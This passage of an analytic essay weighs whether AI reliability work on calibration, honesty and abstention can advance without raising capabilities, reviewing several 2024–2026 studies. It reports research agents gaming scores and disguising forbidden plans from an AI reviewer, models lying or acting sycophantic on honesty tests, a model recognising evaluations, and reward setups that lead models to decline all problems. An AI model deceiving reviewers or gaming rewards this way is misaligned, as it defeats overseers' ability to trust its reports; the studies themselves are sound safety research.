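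Elicitation has the same problem, because a company could use a successful technique to generate better reasoning and then train its next model on the results. This could happen with a project housed at Redwood Research that aims to use elicitation to measure and improve conceptual reasoning in language models. Its team began with questions about acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate might still influence each other by predicting what the others will do. They expect the project to be useful well beyond those questions, and they believe that conceptual research helps many kinds of safety work more than it helps capabilities research.

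### Whether conceptual skill is what AI lacks

These proposals assume that AI does checkable work well and that weak judgement limits it on other work. Two studies from the summer of 2026 allow a rough test of this, because both gave research tasks mainly to the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, hallucination and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the trained model's score. It could also read the other agents' results before trying again.

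On each test, a method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A method that improved these abilities could still pass, so the rule doesn't guard against capabilities externalities.

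The agents succeeded on all ten faults. Their best-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed ideas, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

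This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals.

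In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no score to improve. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

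The agents did all the engineering. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, and then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect the change in the data, and when these failed, it concluded that no such method would work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

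The agents failed even though they were honest about their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. AI-written reviews identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. The harsher AI reviewers may not have had good judgement either, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about them too.

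A second system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Still, the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The two studies suggest that AI research agents do much better with quick, clear feedback, but they don't establish that the agents fail for lack of conceptual skill. Chen's agents had about 150 chances to beat ideas that people had produced in a day, while Kirgis's agents had to match months of work by specialists. Both of Kirgis's agents also ignored the page limit and spent less than half of their model budget, failures that had little to do with conceptual skill. Kirgis and his co-authors disagree about whether the main problem was creativity, judgement or an inability to abandon an approach.

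The evidence also gives some support to the critics' objection that safety work and AI R&D share the same obstacles. The agents failed at both of Kirgis's questions, neither of which was philosophical. They seem to lack a broader kind of research judgement, which AI companies want as much as safety researchers do. Kirgis and colleagues add that an AI able to judge research reliably could drive rapid progress by providing the rewards for reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek's verifier did for proofs.

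However, companies may not need such judgement to make AI more powerful. Many of their goals come with a score, and Chen's agents did well when they had a score. Safety research has more tasks without one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that people and AI may overlook systematic errors in such tasks and become wrongly confident that a system is safe, even if no AI is scheming.

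Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the most advanced AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, companies can already automate much of their work, and better judgement would mainly help safety researchers catch up. But if companies are limited by a lack of new ideas, better judgement would speed them up too, and dangerous AI would arrive sooner along with the help for safety research.

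## Do more capable models score as more reliable?

Hendrycks and Woodside think researchers can work on calibration and honesty without making models more capable, while critics think that most forms of reliability depend on the same skills as AI research. One way to examine this disagreement is to check whether more capable existing models also do better on tests of reliability. Ren and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* with models available in 2024. Hendrycks and Mazeika took part, so they were testing a division they had proposed themselves.

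"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. If a larger model does better on a truthfulness test only because it knows more, its developer can advertise it as safer without having done any safety work.

### How the comparison works

Ren and colleagues began with a table of language models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics or medical exam questions, with one row per model and one column per test. They used 26 chat models, which developers had trained to hold conversations, and repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which had been trained only to predict text. They then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a score of 1 on any test means one standard deviation better than the average model.

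The next step reduces the 12 scores to a single number for each model:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here the z's are the model's rescaled scores and the w's are weights, the same for every model. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The resulting combination is the first principal component. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the weights are similar. If the weights were exactly equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The actual chat models ranged from −7.56, for a very small Qwen model, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so models that did well on one test did tend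 to do well on the others.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, with the safest model first, and compared the two orders. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100% if the orders are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose that four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on truthfulness. Two of them have a d of 1, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

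For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

### Which tests mostly measure accuracy

These are the correlations for the chat models of 2024. A positive figure means that more capable models did better.

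| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented content in a text | 56.7% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

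QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because safety researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on questions that people can't easily answer themselves. But both are scored by the share of correct answers, so the high correlations are unsurprising. TruthfulQA is more interesting because many developers and researchers had treated it as a test of truthfulness or even honesty. Its ranking of the chat models matched the capability tests' ranking about as closely as students' SAT rankings match their ACT rankings, and the amount of computing used in training predicted its results equally well (83.1%).

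The sycophancy result goes the other way, with more capable models repeating the user's preferred answer more often. The correlation was almost the same among base models (−65.6%), so training for conversation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in tests of ethics. More capable models were better at recognising what is morally right (a correlation of 82.2%) but behaved somewhat worse in text adventures that reward deception and the pursuit of power (−49.9%). Knowing the right answer evidently differs from being inclined to give it, but Ren and colleagues warn against using this distinction to guess how a test will correlate with capabilities.

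Results on hallucination depend heavily on the task. HaluEval's correlation with capability was 89.1% for dialogue but only 18.4% for question answering. Results also depend on how a test scores a model that declines to answer. Ren and colleagues gave the chat models the TruthfulQA questions again and had them write their own answers. The correlation was 32.8% when answers were scored only on truthfulness, and 72.9% when they also had to be informative.

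A model can get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only the 50 for which its confidence is high and gets 45 right. The second gives 5 false answers instead of 40, but also 15 fewer correct ones. A test that counts false answers favours the second model and one that counts correct answers favours the first, yet researchers could report either result as a measure of hallucination. A useful test has to reward a model for declining questions it would get wrong and penalise it for declining questions it could answer correctly.

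### Why one measure of calibration follows accuracy

The correlation between calibration and capability depended on the calibration measure. Ren and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rather than with the capabilities score. The correlation was 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, and 95.5% for the Brier score. For image classifiers, the correlations were 15.2% and 98.5%, respectively.

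Ren and colleagues use a shorter breakdown of the Brier score than the one given earlier, with two parts instead of three:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Calibration error is the same as before. Refinement is base uncertainty minus discrimination, the other two terms. It equals the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate at each level of confidence, so it is low when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong at each level.

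A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence is better calibrated than one that is right 90% of the time and always gives 95%.

| Model | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, says 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 points |
| Right 90%, says 95% | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0925 | 5 points |

The second model has a much better Brier score although it is less well calibrated. Even if it were wildly underconfident and gave 52% confidence every time, its calibration error would be 0.1444 and its Brier score 0.2344, still slightly better than the perfectly calibrated model's. In the Brier score, differences in accuracy between models easily outweigh ordinary differences in calibration.

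The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways to correct one finished model. If the correction changes only the confidence attached to each group of answers, refinement stays the same, so any improvement in the score comes from calibration. Ren and colleagues would prefer a measure that excludes accuracy by design, because developers often ignore advice to hold the model fixed.

The results support the claim that calibration, measured this way, is distinct from accuracy. RMS calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so something developers do after the initial training seems to make calibration worse. This problem might be easier to fix than a limit on what the model can learn.

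### How far to trust the 2024 figures

With only 26 chat models, the correlations are imprecise. If the models were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA and −84% to −38% for sycophancy. For RMS calibration error, the range would be about −20% to 55%, which includes both zero and values well above the 40% that Ren and colleagues consider low. The true uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent, as eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

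The models are also old and mostly weak by today's standards. They range from 0.5 billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and a correlation across that range may not hold among the best systems, which differ much less from one another. The correlation can even change sign as models get larger. In their later work on honesty, Ren and colleagues point out that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated common misconceptions more often, and that the trend then reversed with still larger models. The sycophancy result could have reversed since 2024 too.

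Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came close to repeating the study on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 tests, dropped eight tests that were unreliable or uninformative, and checked whether tests meant to measure the same thing ranked the models in the same order. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as tests within each group agreed, which supports treating capability as a single score. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

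Desai and colleagues confirm that scores on many safety tests are closely tied to capability, but none of the seven kinds of safety they studied was honesty, calibration or sycophancy. In their closest result to these topics, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful. If admitting ignorance works similarly, a model could do better on a hallucination test by becoming less willing to answer difficult questions.

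Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format often predicted its results better than its subject did, and that tests in which another AI model grades written answers formed their own group. This raises a possible objection to the 2024 method. Most of the study's 12 capability tests were multiple-choice, as was the main version of TruthfulQA, so some of the 81.2% correlation could reflect a shared format. The format probably doesn't explain much of it, because the correlation was still 72.9% when models wrote their own answers and an AI judged whether the answers were both truthful and informative.

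Small samples are a more serious concern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, compares how rarely models complete harmful tasks with how well they recognise harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions. The correlation was near zero across all the models but unstable in small groups of them. Anyone who tested only a few well-known models could have found a strong correlation by chance.

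### Honesty in later models

The 2024 study had no test that separated honesty from accuracy. The MASK benchmark provided one in 2025, and on it larger models were more accurate but tended to lie more. In a post introducing the benchmark, Ren and colleagues wrote more cautiously that models "do not necessarily become more honest" as they grow.

*Smarter Models Lie Less*, an independent analysis posted on LessWrong, compares public MASK scores with three tests of capability and reaches a more hopeful conclusion.

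| Capability test | Models | Correlation with not lying | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 28 | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 26 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 24 | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 |

The two analyses cover different models and measure capability differently. Ren and colleagues measured it by the amount of computing used in training, and they included small models, whose lies MASK may undercount. The post covers leading models up to Claude Sonnet 4. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for such a capable model, raised all three correlations.

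Comparisons between models from the same company suggest that the developer affects a model's score more than capability does. These scores come from Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard and give the share of cases in which a model did not lie.

| Developer | Earlier model or lower setting | Later model or higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 79.0% | Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning: 95.3% |
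| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 72.3% | The same model with extended reasoning: 82.1% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini, low effort: 49.7% | o3-mini, high effort: 46.8% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 61.4% | Llama 4 Maverick: 49.7% |

Anthropic's model lied less with more reasoning, but OpenAI's showed no clear difference, as the uncertainty ranges overlap. Meta's later model lied more than its earlier one. If capability alone produced honesty, all these comparisons should show less lying in the more capable case. Ren and colleagues attribute the better scores in their original study to developers' design and training choices. They also found that models tended to lie less when their answers to other questions showed a stronger preference for honest outcomes.

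High scores on the leaderboard can be misleading because it counts a model as not lying when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Scale Labs reports that such cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of each model's total. If they make up 30%, a model that scores 60% is openly honest only 30% of the time. MASK also doesn't count misleading omissions as lies, though Ren and colleagues acknowledged in a discussion of the test that omissions can still manipulate what a user believes.

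MASK also may not always measure lying. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49* newsletter suggested that more capable models may simply be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. But recognising afterwards that a statement was false doesn't show that the model would deceive someone for its own purposes.

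Honest mistakes can also look like lies. For a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, including cases in which a model dropped a correct answer to please the user. When another AI model reviewed the examples with all the facts, about 25% of the labels changed. If weaker models are confused more often and a test records some of their confusion as deception, more capable models will seem more honest by comparison than they really are.

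The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that in late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in the organisation's capability rankings but ninth on its index of risky behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and had the best score on the risk index. The index averages six tests, and only MASK and a measure of overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam directly concern reliability, so the difference may have little to do with honesty or calibration. The newsletter also says that, according to Anthropic's own audit, Claude Opus 4.5 showed a tendency to be dishonest and to recognise when it was being evaluated. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, their honesty scores are less trustworthy.

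### What a correlation cannot show

A correlation between capability and honesty across models doesn't show how changing one would affect the other. Developers who spend more on computing may also spend more on honesty training, which would make more capable models more honest even if neither quality affected the other.

Test scores can correlate closely with capability across models even when a method that improves the scores adds no capability. For example, the Brier score is nearly a measure of accuracy across models, but the earlier correction of model A's confidence improved the model's Brier score without changing any of its answers. Critics who cite a high correlation as proof that a project will speed up AI also need evidence about the project's method.

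Ren and colleagues also argue that when a safety property correlates highly with capability, safety researchers should usually leave it to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist. But a rank correlation describes only the order of the models' scores, not how high they are. If five models, from least to most capable, scored 50.1%, 50.2%, 50.3%, 50.4% and 50.5% on a test of judging safety plans, the correlation would be 100%, but none would be fit to judge a plan. Demski's concern is that AI will speed up research before its judgement is good enough, and a correlation doesn't show when it will be good enough.

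Models with better scores can also be more dangerous. More capable chat models did better on TruthfulQA, but they also knew more that could help someone make biological weapons. On a test that gives higher scores for knowing less of this, scores had a −87.5% correlation with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-5 can be more dangerous than GPT-2 simply because it can produce harmful instructions that GPT-2 could not.

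A method that improves reliability can also raise capabilities, even if the two are uncorrelated across existing models. Suppose that calibration is unrelated to accuracy across 26 models, and a researcher then trains one of them to check each step of its reasoning. Its confidence becomes more accurate, but it also corrects some of its mistakes and solves 70% of problems instead of 60%. The original correlation didn't reflect this effect, because none of the 26 models had received that training.

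## What happens to capability when a model is trained to be more reliable?

The more direct test is to retrain a model to be more reliable and measure how its other abilities change. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with small models. Many of their methods are based on the same explanation of why models give confident answers on weak grounds.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, developers train a model to imitate a huge collection of text. If the text never gives someone's birthday, the model can't work it out, because no pattern connects names with dates. But it has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it can produce one with an invented date.

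To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge of statements, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then test the judge on an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones. Apart from some small corrections,

share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements the judge gets wrong

The judge can do little better than guess on birthdays the model has never seen, so the judge is wrong about half the time. Nearly every such birthday the model generates is false. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

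A finished product could avoid inventing facts by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would be almost useless for research.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess made with 30% confidence earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

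They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the guess at 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. The paper itself gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay at any confidence above 67%, and a model that was 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction.

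A model that learns to admit ignorance may do worse on the usual capability tests even as it becomes a better research assistant, which makes capabilities externalities harder to measure.

### Whether reasoning training makes models worse at declining

If right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, reasoning models should be especially bad at declining to answer, because developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one, the model has to work out how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting information needed to solve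 them.

Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were better at answering questions that had answers, but 24% worse on average at declining to answer questions that didn't. They were worse at declining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on most. When one of the models, s1.1, was given longer to reason, its accuracy rose further, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

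Tülu 3's developers released versions from several stages of training, which show how its ability to decline questions changed. For most kinds of question, the model got better at declining to answer while it was trained on example answers and people's preferences, then worse after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined about equally well on average.

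The models in that study are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer ones. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions showed a larger drop in performance from answerable to unanswerable questions, and all of them were worse than people at declining to answer. None was a leading system, so the problem could be smaller in the best models.

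The reasoning models often noticed that something was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models did so within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Some filled the gap with an estimate, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and used it in the calculation. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally recognise that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so.

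In these cases, the models need to report a doubt they already have, much like model C in the earlier example. This supports the case for separating honesty from accuracy, because the remedy need not teach the model anything about the subject. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to decline more often just by describing in the instructions when they shouldn't answer. The results also weaken the argument for leaving reliability to ordinary progress, since a standard way of making models more capable made this part of reliability worse.

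### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward used in reinforcement learning. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer at 10% confidence earns only −0.01.

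One might worry that the model would learn to give answers it knows to be wrong, with no confidence, since those are easy to predict. A reward for calibration alone would allow this, because such an answer gets a perfect Brier score. The combined reward does not. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly. Some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance would earn about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report zero confidence, and earn 0.

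The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained it on mathematics. They then tested each version on other sets of questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

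| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
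| Mathematics, with calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, with calibration and worked examples | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Rewarding calibration hardly affected accuracy on the kind of question used in training. On other tests, accuracy compared with ordinary training was 2.3 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 1.6 points lower in the second, so the results don't show a consistent general gain. Calibration improved in every comparison, but calibration error on unfamiliar tests was still large.

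Before the reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues trained the model in the last row on 500 examples of how to analyse one's uncertainty. It ended up with the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other tests fell below that of the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the examples caused it to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

These figures support Hendrycks and Woodside's view. The model's confidence became much better calibrated while its accuracy stayed about the same, even though the team changed the model itself instead of correcting a finished one. But accuracy is only one measure of capability, and the new confidence figures were useful in other ways.

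### Rewarding a model for declining

Other researchers reward models for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a score of 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for inventing an answer. The usual scheme gives −1 for both, so training doesn't favour admitting ignorance.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also rewarded efficiency. Their training rewarded models for answering or declining correctly, and deducted up to half a point in proportion to how much of their reasoning came after they first identified missing information. A model that identified the gap in sentence 20 and declined after 100 sentences would earn 0.6, while one that stopped at sentence 20 would earn 1. This training raised the share of unanswerable questions the models declined by an average of 17.5 percentage points in the detailed results (the paper's summary gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points,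 and performance on other reasoning tests held up.

The models' reasoning also became 44% shorter. If computation is proportional to length, the same computing power would produce about 1.8 times as many answers. AI companies would want this gain, which accuracy doesn't measure. A simpler reward largely avoided this side effect. When Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and correct refusals, the models still got better at declining and lost only 2 points of accuracy, but their reasoning stayed about as long as before.

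Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that when they rewarded refusals, some models trained with standard methods stopped solving problems altogether. They gave a model 1 point for success, nothing for an error and an intermediate reward for falling back on a safe alternative such as declining. Suppose the intermediate reward is 0.4 and a model solves 20% of its problems. Declining everything then earns twice as much as attempting everything. The model would earn still more by attempting only the problems it has more than a 40% chance of solving, but once it declines nearly always, it makes too few attempts for the training to find and reinforce successful ones.

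Their remedy was to maximise, for each problem,

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

where S is the probability of success and E the probability of an error. As S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. They trained one model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics under five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the most cautious instruction cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its success rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

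That loss is larger than it looks. The model was right at most 20.9% of the time under the boldest instruction, so it lost at least one in seven of its right answers when told to be cautious. If it attempted every problem under the boldest instruction, it would have gotten about 21 of every 100 right and 79 wrong, compared with about 18 right, 9 wrong and 73 declined under the cautious one. The share of its answers that were right would then have risen from about one in five to two in three. Both results come from the same trained model, so they show the effect of the cautious instruction but not how the training affected the model's mathematical ability.

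In another experiment, caution made a model more successful. Arora and colleagues trained the model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which revealing a hidden mine ends the game. They counted it as falling back if the model avoided every mine but didn't finish the board.

| Reward for falling back | Completed the board | Hit a mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
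| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

The version that got no reward for falling back hit far more mines late in the game, when it was unlikely to finish and had nothing to lose by taking risks. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution led the other versions to safer positions, from which they could finish more easily.

Of these experiments, this one supports the critics most clearly, because a reward meant to reduce errors raised task success by 10 points. Long research projects also contain steps that are hard to undo, such as overwriting data or spending a month's computing budget. But Arora and colleagues tested their method on only one small model in one game, not on programming or other long tasks.

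### Training for honesty

Honesty training can also cover a model's own mistakes and aims. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit errors on simple tasks and found that this honesty carried over to very different situations, including questions about hidden objectives. The models had received those objectives in written instructions, with strong orders not to reveal them. An objective acquired during training might be harder to uncover, since the model might pursue it without being able to describe it.

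Such training could make an AI research agent more useful without improving its research. An agent that admitted skipping a test would keep its supervisor from building on the untested result. But if training rewarded only the admission, the agent would have no new incentive to run the test.

Other evidence suggests that a model can lose honesty without losing its skills. Developers often train a general model further on one subject, such as law, and it may then answer questions it would previously have declined. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) concludes that this training damages the model's ability to express ignorance but not its knowledge of its own limits. The researchers restored the parts of the network most important for expressing ignorance to their earlier values, then adjusted them to work with the parts that served the new task. Honesty recovered with negligible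 loss of performance on that task.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), researchers deliberately made models less honest by mixing examples of bad behaviour into otherwise ordinary training data. When these examples made up 1% of the data, one model's honesty score fell by 25%. The models showed no systematic decline in capability, and another model's score on school mathematics rose from 77.41 to 78.54.

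In these studies, a small change in training altered models' honesty but barely affected their capability, which suggests that the two are distinct. The studies don't rule out side effects on capability from other honesty methods, least of all from teaching a model to find its own errors.

### What carries over to other subjects

Critics worry most about gains that spread from one subject to another, as in their example of logic puzzles and mathematics. A plausible explanation is that the same habits help with both, such as working through every case and looking for contradictions. If so, developers could improve a model's general reasoning by training it on problems that seem narrow and harmless.

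Damani and colleagues' results show that such gains don't always follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA raised accuracy on that kind of question by 23 points, but raised accuracy on six other tests by only 0.6. Training on mathematics raised accuracy by about 17 points on mathematics and about 5 on other tests. These results don't fit a simple rule that training on anything difficult improves everything.

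When a model learns to express doubt, that behavior carries over to new tasks more readily. Training with the calibration reward on HotpotQA roughly halved calibration error on other tests, from 0.40 to 0.21, while ordinary training increased it. Arora and colleagues used only mathematics to teach their model when to decline, then tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history, medicine and moral questions. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. The score rose from 0.472 under a bold instruction to 0.677 under the most cautious one. An ordinary chat model of similar size scored 0.590.

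Unwanted habits can spread in the same way. The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues studied had learned from problems with definite answers, and they then gave definite answers to questions that lacked necessary information, rested on false premises or concerned matters of opinion.

So far, researchers have made models more cautious across subjects without making them much more skilled, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for. A critic could reply that this caution would also let OpenAI supervise its research agents less closely.

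These results are weaker evidence about training on philosophy or strategy. All of the experiments used questions with a known answer or a known gap, so training could reward the right response. For most philosophical questions, the reward would have to depend on somebody's judgement of the argument. To test whether philosophical training also improves AI research ability, one could train one of two identical models on philosophy and then give both the same AI research tasks. If the trained model were better only at philosophy, the training would have produced the narrow improvement that critics doubt is possible.

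### More useful at the same accuracy

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and its user has time to check 25 and correct any errors. Checking 25 at random finds 5 of the 20 errors on average, which raises the number of right answers to 85. Now suppose the system's stated confidence is lower for 25 of the answers, and 15 of the errors are among them. Checking those 25 raises the number to 95. To do as well with random checks, the user would have to check 75.

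The system's own accuracy is 80% either way. As with models B and D earlier, calibration alone doesn't make the difference. A system that states 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated but saves the user no checks. Suppose it instead states 40% for the 25 doubtful answers, of which 10 are right, and 93% for the other 75, of which 70 are right. It is then just as well calibrated and saves the user 50 checks.

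Damani and colleagues measured this kind of help with AUROC, which here is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Their model trained on HotpotQA in the ordinary way scored 0.50, so its confidence didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The model trained with the calibration reward scored 0.69.

They also trained a second model to estimate whether each answer from a finished mathematics model was right, without changing the mathematics model. This should be the safest case for Hendrycks and Woodside, because the answers can't change. Accuracy stayed at 72.9%, but AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.78. With an AUROC of 0.78, the second model could, for example, flag 33 of 100 answers and catch 20 of the 27 errors. Checking those 33 answers and correcting the errors would leave 93 right answers, compared with 82 if the 33 were chosen at random.

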